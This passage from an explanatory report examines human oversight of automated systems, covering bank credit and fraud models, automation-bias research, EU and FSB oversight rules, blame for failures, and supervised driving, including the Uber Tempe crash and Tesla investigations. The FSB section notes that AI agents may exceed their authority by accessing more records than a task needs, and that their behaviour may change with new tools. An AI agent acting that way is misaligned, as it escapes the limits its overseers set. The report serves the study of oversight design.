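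Another problem is the data. *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), by Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson, found that US credit scores predict default less precisely for groups that lenders have historically underserved, mainly because their credit files contain less information. Suppose two applicants have almost empty files and true default risks of 4 and 20 per cent. A model that can't tell them apart may give both a risk of 12 per cent. Daniel's lender would refuse both, although the first would have qualified automatically with a fuller file. Improving the model's mathematics would do little for this applicant without better data.

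The FSB suggests lenders could fill these gaps with alternative data, such as a person's cash flow and payment behaviour. This may widen access to loans, though the FSB gives no figures for how many more people have received them as a result. Applicants must also give lenders more personal information, but may learn no more about the lender's model.

Automation makes lending faster and more consistent, but a consistent system also repeats its mistakes. Wells Fargo's faulty filter affected more than a million accounts, whereas a prejudiced branch manager could harm the customers of one branch. If someone checks the records, a pattern of mistakes by one system is easier to find than the varied prejudices of hundreds of managers. The evidence is mixed on whether staff who review automated decisions improve on the model.

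### Control by the bank or by the machine

Before banks used scoring models, branch managers had the authority to grant loans, and some customers could influence their decisions. This favoured people who were confident, well connected or similar to the manager. Scoring models moved much of that influence to head office, which can now change lending policy in every branch in an afternoon.

Customers have also lost some control to companies outside the bank. Before the SCHUFA ruling, OQ dealt with a lender that could not explain the score and an agency that denied having made the decision. SCHUFA could have explained the score because it knew the factors and weights, but it chose to keep them secret.

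The model itself is the obstacle when it is so complex that even the bank's specialists cannot explain why it flagged a particular customer. The employee who answers the phone may then be unable to explain or override the result. But more senior staff can usually still release the money, change the threshold or assign a person to the case. Wells Fargo's customers waited two weeks because of how the bank had set up its process.

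Daniel's best chance of reversing a refusal may be to correct his data rather than dispute the decision. If he shows that the unpaid phone bill was the phone company's mistake, the credit agency should remove it from his file. He can then apply again, and the same software will accept him at 3.9 per cent without anyone at the bank reconsidering his case. A customer with a frozen account does not have this option, because the bank may not tell them which fact to correct.

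## Human review of automated decisions

A loan applicant assessed by a scoring model may have the right to ask for a person to review a refusal. That right helps the applicant only if the reviewer can find a mistake and is willing to act on it. The same applies to review by an underwriter who signs mortgage decisions or an analyst who releases held payments. These employees have formal authority over the case, but how much control they have in practice depends on what they know, how much time they have and what happens to them when they disagree with the software's output.

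### Approval without judgement

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. It can cause errors of omission, as when an analyst misses an obvious fraud because the software raised no alert. It can also cause errors of commission, as when an underwriter refuses a loan on the software's advice although the applicant's documents contradict that advice.

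Unlike automation bias, which is a weakness in a person's judgement, quasi-automation is a weakness in how an organisation arranges the work. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, defines it as including people only as "a basic rubber-stamping mechanism" in an otherwise automated system. One of his examples is border control, where a guard has an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, according to an estimate by the EU's border agency. Wagner argues that officers will in practice search anyone whom an algorithm picks out from passenger records, partly because the police use the searches to test the algorithm. Officers may in theory ignore the recommendation, and they are personally liable for the search. Wagner relies partly on private conversations for this account, so it is useful as an illustration but is weaker evidence of how common the practice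 is.

Wagner lists seven signs of quasi-automation, including too little time, poor qualifications, missing information and heavy liability for the person if the system fails. In its draft guidance of June 2026, the FSB says that overseers need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Together, these criteria suggest that an effective reviewer needs information, time, competence and the power to reject a decision without penalty.

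An underwriter who sees only Daniel's 14.2 per cent risk of default has nothing to check it against. She needs his documents and an explanation of what raised the score. Many firms may struggle to provide that explanation. In the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, only half of financial firms used methods for explaining AI models, and 52 per cent of AI vendors said their clients had little or no expertise in such methods.

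Penalties for overriding a model can be hard to see. Suppose the underwriter must write a page of reasons whenever she overrides the model, but can agree with it by clicking a button. If she approves Daniel and he defaults, her manager will ask why she ignored the score. If she refuses him, nobody will find out whether he would have repaid. The extra work and the risk of blame give her good reasons not to override the model, even though she has all the formal power she needs to do so.

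Wagner also suggests that a reviewer who very rarely disagrees with the machine probably has too little agency. However, the rate of disagreement is hard to interpret. If a model is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, a perfect reviewer will override only 2 per cent of its decisions, and so will a reviewer who reads nothing and rejects every fiftieth case. A bank can tell them apart by adding test cases with known errors and counting how many each reviewer finds. Airport security services do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

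### Seconds per case

Time is the easiest condition to calculate. Suppose the bank in the earlier fraud example handles its million payments in one day and holds each payment its model flags until an analyst has checked it. Its 30 analysts each spend seven hours a day on these checks, for a total of 756,000 seconds.

| Fraud threshold | Payments held per day | Time for each payment | Analysts needed for five minutes each |
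|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30,920 | 24 seconds | 369 |
| Medium | 10,890 | 69 seconds | 130 |
| High | 1,699 | 7 minutes 25 seconds | 21 |

In 24 seconds, an analyst can read the amount, the recipient and the score, but cannot phone the customer. Whoever sets the threshold therefore determines how much authority the analysts have in practice. If a manager lowers the threshold from medium to low after a month of heavy fraud, the analysts have almost two-thirds less time for each payment, though their formal powers stay the same.

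The bank could instead spend five minutes on each of 2,520 payments and let the model's decision stand for the rest. At the medium threshold, the analysts would then check 23 per cent of held payments. If they chose these at random and correctly released 90 per cent of the honest ones, they would free about 2,080 payments a day. A 69-second check of every held payment would free more only if it released at least 21 per cent of the honest ones. To know which arrangement is better, the bank must measure what its analysts find in 69 seconds. Checking fewer payments properly would, however, stop the bank from claiming that a person decided every case.

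Software engineers have a similar problem. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that the volume and speed of AI-generated code make traditional manual review "near impossible". A firm that adopts a coding agent to save time will save less if its engineers read every line it writes.

### Experiments on reviewers

Much of the early evidence on automation bias comes from simulated flying and industrial control. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this evidence in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found that the bias affects both experts and beginners, whether they work alone or in teams, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

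*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports a well-known experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it missed the event 41 per cent of the time, while those without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it in about 65 per cent of cases, even though they could see that the gauges contradicted it and knew the gauges were reliable.

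Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment closer to banking. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from AI. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, though the participants' own prejudices still affected those decisions.

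In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and their answers showed they needed guidance on when to override the AI. Another likely reason for the result is that discrimination is hard to see in a single case. A reviewer may find a plausible reason to refuse one woman a loan, and notice a problem only after comparing hundreds of refusals. An auditor with all the records is better placed to find the pattern than an underwriter who sees one file at a time.

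Recent studies also find that people trust generative AI and automated suggestions too much. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases, with recommendations from a language model, to 44 doctors who had completed training in how to use AI. For half the doctors, three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the others. The trial was small and concerned medicine, but its result agrees with the earlier finding that training does not remove the bias.

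The design of the review task also affects how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Some only had to flag errors, while others also had to correct them. Those who had to make corrections accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because agreeing saved them work. A bank that makes its underwriters write a page for each override may therefore get fewer justified overrides as well as fewer careless ones. The study also found that people who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than people who favoured it.

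### When overrides help and when they do harm

A reviewer can catch many errors and still make decisions worse overall. Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer overrides 100 decisions, of which 40 were wrong and 60 were right. She has corrected 40 errors and created 60, so the total rises from 100 to 120. For yes-or-no decisions, overrides reduce errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct.

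The best evidence that human judgement can improve automated lending is *Machine + Man* (2020), by Anna Costello, Andrea Down and Mihir Mehta. They ran a randomised field experiment with lenders who used a machine-generated credit model, giving the treatment group, but not the control group, a slider to adjust the model's recommendation. On average, the adjustments contained information about borrowers' later credit performance that the model had missed. This is plausible, because a lender may learn from a phone call that a customer has lost a major contract, months before the loss appears in the data.

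Other studies found that managers and judges often did worse than the system they overruled. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. New recruits stayed about 15 per cent longer after the firms adopted the test. Managers who overruled its recommendations more often hired people who left sooner, which suggests that the managers were acting more on bias or poor judgement than on useful private knowledge.

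*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, examined US judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial. When overriding the algorithm, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent outperformed it. An organisation that gives every reviewer the same power to override may therefore lose accuracy overall, even if a few reviewers use that power very well.

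People may also recognise a faulty score without being told about the fault. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused the software to display some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval. The workers had information from the call and case records, as well as experience of similar cases. Accurate information alone is not enough for people to catch a faulty recommendation, since the students in the flight simulation had it too.

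Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to reduce it when the AI was better. This is a serious problem for human review, because firms usually automate the tasks that software does well. But these are averages from experiments, and a reviewer who usually adds little may still be valuable when the software fails.

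### Green's objection to oversight rules

The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and cited evidence that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. In his view, the policies therefore create a false sense of security and make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed or controversial systems. An agency can answer concerns about a system's accuracy by saying that a person makes the final decision, and both the agency and the vendor can blame that person when something goes wrong.

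Green proposes "institutional oversight". An agency should have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve the justification before the agency adopts the system. A commercial bank has no equivalent of a democratic vote, but a financial supervisor could require the same evidence before a bank automates its loan refusals.

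The main reply is that the evidence is against badly designed review, which organisations can improve. The Allegheny call workers noticed wrong scores, and the lenders with a slider added useful information. A bank could choose its best reviewers, give them enough time and test them with planted errors. If it abolished human review and kept the software, Daniel would lose his chance to explain the unpaid phone bill to someone who could change the decision.

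Green would answer that a bank should not use the software if it cannot show that its review works. The dispute is mostly about who must provide the evidence, and when. Green has the stronger case for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as a long account freeze, because customers bear the harm while the bank improves its process. But delaying an automated system leaves people with human decisions, which may be slower and more prejudiced. A delay could prevent gains like the increase in lending to Black-owned firms after banks automated their loan processing.

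### What regulators ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

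These rules, which will apply to credit scoring from December 2027, cover reviewers' information, competence and power to refuse. They do not set a minimum time for each case, but Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a regulator could object to a bank that gives its reviewers 24 seconds. Nor do the rules forbid firms to penalise staff who override the system. The requirement that reviewers be aware of automation bias is probably the least useful, given the evidence that instructions do not prevent it.

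The FSB's draft guidance says more about how firms can organise oversight. It is voluntary, and describes several forms that a firm can combine.

| Form of oversight in the FSB's draft | What people do | Example or use |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | Health insurance claims, where accuracy matters more than speed |
| Human-on-the-loop | Intervene periodically or when necessary | A chatbot passes frustrated customers to staff |
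| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from AI that helps with monitoring | Firms with too many AI systems to watch by hand |
| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy a system has and set its limits | AI agents |
| Kill switch | Stop the system or restrict what it can do | Algorithmic trading |
| Contestability | Hear appeals and correct outcomes | Customers who challenge a loan refusal |

In the five-role scheme, a human-in-the-loop is an approver and a human-on-the-loop is an observer. Using AI to monitor other AI saves time but adds another possible point of failure. At Citigroup in 2022, monitoring software hid from staff nearly all the notices about suspended orders.

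The FSB's draft also suggests that firms reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions, record when staff override the AI, and investigate reviewers who approve everything. It suggests that people who did not build a system should monitor it after launch, because they are likely to be more objective. For AI agents, firms can require one or two people to approve payments above a set amount. They can also record which databases an agent uses, because an agent that looks up more customer records than its task requires may be exceeding its authority.

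The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the guidance says that more intensive oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses, and that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) explains that the degree of oversight depends on a system's importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability.

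The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents do not reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts. A manager may reasonably check an employee less closely after a year of good work, but an agent's good record may tell a reviewer little once someone has given the agent access to another system.

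Breeden of the Bank of England said in her June speech that firms probably cannot keep a person in the loop for everything an agent does, and that more sophisticated governance and accountability may be needed. In *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, Seers called the speech a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient.

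The fraud team's arithmetic supports Breeden's view. If an agent takes 50 actions to complete a task and a person spends 30 seconds approving each one, the approvals take 25 minutes, which may be longer than doing the task by hand. Breeden's position is also compatible with the FSB's guidance and Article 14, neither of which requires a person to approve every action. All three allow people to set limits, watch most actions and approve a selected few.

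That arrangement depends on how the firm selects the few cases for review. If an agent asks for approval only when its confidence is low, reviewers will never see the mistakes it makes with high confidence. A trigger based on the amount of money will miss a pattern of small errors. The FSB's draft suggests that people also spot-check the output of generative AI periodically. If they choose some cases at random, they can find errors that the triggers miss and estimate how common those errors are.

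### Who answers for a mistake

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a person who had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers.

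One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room appeared to show that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes, although poor design and training had made those mistakes much more likely.

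An analyst with 69 seconds for each payment could end up in the same position. If she releases a fraudulent payment, the record will include her name and her click, but not the name of the manager who set her caseload. Wagner argues that people with little agency should not carry heavy liability, and points to aviation as a better model. EU rules on reporting aviation incidents call for a "just culture", in which organisations do not punish front-line staff for mistakes in keeping with their training and experience, but do not tolerate gross negligence. Elish's argument does not excuse operators like the Citigroup trader, who had the information and the power to stop the mistaken order.

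The opposite worry is that nobody will be answerable. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it, and that the makers and operators of learning machines may be unable to predict what those machines will do. In that case, no individual deserves the blame for the harm to the customer.

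A firm can create both problems at once by disciplining the analyst while the executives who bought the system and set the caseload escape scrutiny. Regulators can reduce both by making the firm and its senior managers responsible for the whole arrangement, even if no one could have predicted a particular output. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB consider overall accountability more important than adding reviewers. Accountability encourages firms to prevent harm and can give customers a route to compensation, but it does not stop a wrong decision as it happens. Knight Capital was fully accountable for its router in 2012 but could not switch it off in time.

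Financial firms were more likely than regulators to name loss of human oversight as a leading risk in the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The share was 55 per cent among firms and 60 per cent among traditional institutions, compared with 42 per cent among regulators. The same answer also covered "collective forgetting", in which staff lose the knowledge to do the work by hand, so the figures do not separate the two concerns. Regulators were more likely to name gaps in governance and control, at 50 per cent compared with 33 per cent of firms. The two groups may differ because firms see skills fade in their own offices, while regulators look for a clear line of responsibility.

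The groups also disagree about who should answer when AI causes harm.

| Who should be primarily accountable | Financial firms | AI vendors | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulated financial firm | 18% | 16% | 38% |
| Several parties, through shared or joint liability | 22% | 24% | 9% |
| The vendor directly | 8% | 5% | 3% |
| It depends on the case | 35% | 39% | 29% |

Under shared liability, each party pays only for its own part of the harm, while under joint liability the customer can claim the full amount from any of them. Joint liability might therefore be better for a customer, because shared liability could leave her trying to prove how much of a wrong refusal was the bank's fault and how much the vendor's. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance cautions that regulators' low support for these arrangements may come from doubts about how they would work in practice rather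 than opposition in principle.

If the bank alone answers to the customer, the customer has one organisation to complain to, and that organisation controls how many analysts check its decisions and how long they have for each. A bank that has to pay for every wrong refusal has a financial reason to give analysts more than 69 seconds per decision. It can still try to recover its losses from the vendor through their contract.

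## Drivers and pilots who supervise automation

Drivers and pilots can override their automation by hand or foot, which gives them more direct power than most bank reviewers have. But while a payment held for review stays on hold until an analyst reaches it, drivers and pilots must take over a machine that is already moving. A car at 70 mph travels 31 metres every second its driver spends working out what is wrong. Whether a driver or pilot succeeds depends on whether they were watching, whether they understand what the machine is doing and how much time is left.

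### The levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, published the scale usually used to describe driving automation in 2014. Its six levels differ mainly in who must watch the road and who must respond when the software cannot handle a situation.

| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who responds when the system cannot cope |
|---|---|---|---|
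| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver, immediately and perhaps without warning |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | System | Driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives in certain conditions | System | System, by stopping safely |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | System | System |

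A driver using Level 2 automation may have nothing to do for an hour, but must react at once if the car steers towards a barrier. At Level 3, the driver is allowed to read e-mail until the car signals that they must take over.

The levels describe how the driver and the system divide duties, so a higher level does not mean more capable software. Some Level 2 systems steer through city junctions, while some Level 3 systems work only in motorway traffic jams. A manufacturer that labels its system Level 2 makes the driver responsible for catching every mistake. In the five-role scheme this driver is an observer, but has less protection than a dealer watching a trading algorithm. This is because a trading firm can cap order sizes in advance, whereas a carmaker cannot list every hazard on the road.

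### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic argument about supervising automation comes from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants, such as chemical works, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argued that designers who see the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

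Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. A former expert who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner. Yet operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, when they need more skill than usual.

Taking over also requires knowing what the machine has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how the plant was running. A person who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information.

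According to the research Bainbridge cited, even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

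Automation makes a system more dangerous overall only if people get worse at catching the machine's failures faster than those failures become rarer. Her argument does not show that this happens. These invented figures for a car illustrate how the two effects combine.

| Failures per million trips | Share the driver catches | Failures nobody catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 10 |
| 100 | 80% | 20 |
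| 10 | 50% | 5 |

The first car fails so often that its driver stays alert. The second fails a tenth as often but is twice as dangerous, because its driver has begun to relax. The third is the safest, although its driver misses half of the failures. A developer that improves a supervised system may therefore make it more dangerous for a time before making it safer.

Bainbridge also suggested remedies. A plant that is simple and cheap to shut down should shut down automatically. An aircraft in flight has to be kept stable instead, so its crew needs regular practice flying by hand or in a simulator. Automation failures should also be obvious, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it.

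### Takeover times

Researchers usually measure takeover time from when an alert or a hazard appears to when the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined results from 129 experiments, with 4,556 participants in total. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

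Multiplying these times by 70 mph (31.3 metres a second) gives the distance the car travels before the driver does anything.

| Takeover time | What it represents | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 seconds | Shortest average | 22 metres |
| 2.72 seconds | Average of all conditions | 85 metres |
| 3.61 seconds | Average with a phone or other device in the hand | 113 metres |
| 10 seconds | Warning time that an earlier review considered adequate | 313 metres |
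| 19.79 seconds | Longest average | 619 metres |

Stopping the car then takes another 70 metres under hard braking (7 metres per second squared), so a driver with an average takeover time needs about 155 metres in all.

The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. People generally took over faster when the situation was urgent. They were about 1.3 seconds slower when holding a device, and one second faster the second time they had to take over. This improvement supports Bainbridge's point about practice, since a driver on a real road may face the first emergency after months of uneventful driving.

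Alerts shorten take-over time, but reviews disagree about how much. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues compared directly, an alert cut the average by 0.58 seconds. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies of Levels 2 and 3, reports a reduction of about 65 per cent. A car can give an alert only if its software detects that the driver needs to take over.

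These figures probably make takeovers look safer than they are. Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car, and people in a simulator know that something is likely to happen. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) point out that averages hide much slower drivers, and that collisions come from those outliers. They add that the analysis measured how fast drivers took over, not how well. A driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds and swerves into the next lane counts as having taken over quickly.

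### The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software, and Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

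| Seconds before impact | What the software recorded or did | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path | 44 mph |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" | 45 mph |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | 45 mph |
| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | 44 mph |
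| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and began a one-second pause | 43 mph |
| 0.2 | The pause ended, an alert sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown | 41 mph |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took the wheel | 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software could not predict where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no movement from which to project a path. It treated anything classified as "other" as stationary. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to handle pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although the company's operators sometimes encountered such pedestrians and its training covered them.

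The pause was a separate design choice, made because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to act, but it gave no alert during that second. Afterwards it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision completely. By then hard braking could not prevent the collision, so the software did not brake hard even to reduce the force of the impact. The alert sounded when the car was less than four metres from Herzberg.

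The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off because its radar and the radar in Uber's self-driving system might interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with the emergency braking active. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed ideal sensors, but in a British insurance research centre's track test, the same model also avoided the dummy pedestrian or greatly reduced the impact speed.

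Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. That is close to the average takeover time in the experiments, so even an attentive operator might have had little time to spare, although Uber required operators to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake.

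Uber's decisions had made its operators less likely to pay attention. Five months earlier, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed the contributing causes as Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

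When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and installed cameras that sent an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also changed its radar frequency so that the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. These changes needed no scientific advance, so Uber could probably have made most of them before the crash.

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. The case partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, though Vasquez, unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, had chosen to look away.

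### How Tesla monitors its drivers

Private car owners now do a similar job to Vasquez's without being employed or trained for it. Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the one ahead. Its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also follows a route, changes lanes and handles junctions. Both are Level 2, so the driver must supervise at all times.

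Tesla checks drivers' attention with a sensor that detects slight turning force on the wheel and, in newer cars, a camera above the mirror that tracks the driver's head and eyes. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives increasingly insistent warnings, and it can suspend access to the system if the driver repeatedly fails to respond. The wheel sensor can show that a hand is on the wheel but not where the driver is looking. The camera checks attention more directly, but its effectiveness depends on how long Tesla lets a driver look away. In December 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the latest version of FSD would let drivers text in some traffic conditions, although most US states ban texting at the wheel.

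The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. In April 2024 it reported on 467 relevant crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Thirteen of those crashes were fatal. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for the freedom Autopilot gave them. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings through a software update, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was enough.

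Later investigations have focused on software errors. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) describes an inquiry that NHTSA opened in October 2025 into 2.88 million Teslas with FSD, after 58 reports of traffic violations, including running red lights. The reports covered 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded another inquiry, covering about 3.2 million cars, into whether FSD detects when glare or dust impairs its cameras and warns the driver. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* notes that nine crashes, one of them fatal, preceded the upgrade.

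Driver attention also remains a problem. Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that a US congressman asked NHTSA in September whether Tesla's monitoring works. In October a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in California and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but Digital Trends cautions that investigators had not confirmed FSD was on. Forty-three videos cannot show how often drivers fall asleep, but if FSD was active in even some of those cars, its monitoring failed at its most basic task, keeping drivers attentive.

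Tesla publishes figures that show fewer crashes per mile with its systems engaged than for US driving in general. The comparison is weak because Teslas are newer than the average car and their owners use the systems more on some roads than on others. Drivers also prevent crashes by correcting the software's mistakes, so the figures measure the driver and the software together. Outsiders have trouble producing better evidence. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) found three more fatal crashes in federal records that list one of the systems as engaged, but redactions limit what the public can learn about them. An engaged system also did not necessarily cause the crash.

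### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the trial of their claim against Tesla led to the first federal jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot crash.

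In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and ordered it to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame and that his foot on the accelerator had overridden the car's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had misled drivers about it. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 Tesla video that the judge mentioned before the trial. In the caption, Tesla said that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons", and it later emerged that the company had staged the footage.

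The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, objects that Tesla did nothing bad enough to deserve punishment, since the jury held the driver mainly responsible (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, reports that Florida's attorney general has also supported Tesla's appeal. The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had enough evidence that Tesla misled McGee (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still open on 9 November, when Tesla again blamed the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

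If the court removed only the punitive damages, Tesla would still owe $42.6 million and the jury's division of blame would stand. That division matters more to other carmakers, because they could no longer assume that a warning to stay attentive makes the driver solely responsible. They would also have a financial reason to monitor drivers' attention better.

### Supervised driving in Europe

The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved Tesla's supervised system on 10 April 2026. EU law lets other member states recognise that approval individually. Cook reports in *Tesla's driver-assist system wins provisional approval ahead of EU-wide vote* that Italy became the twelfth country to allow the system in late November, extending approval to countries with almost 30 per cent of the EU's population. It remains a Level 2 system everywhere, and drivers are still fully responsible.

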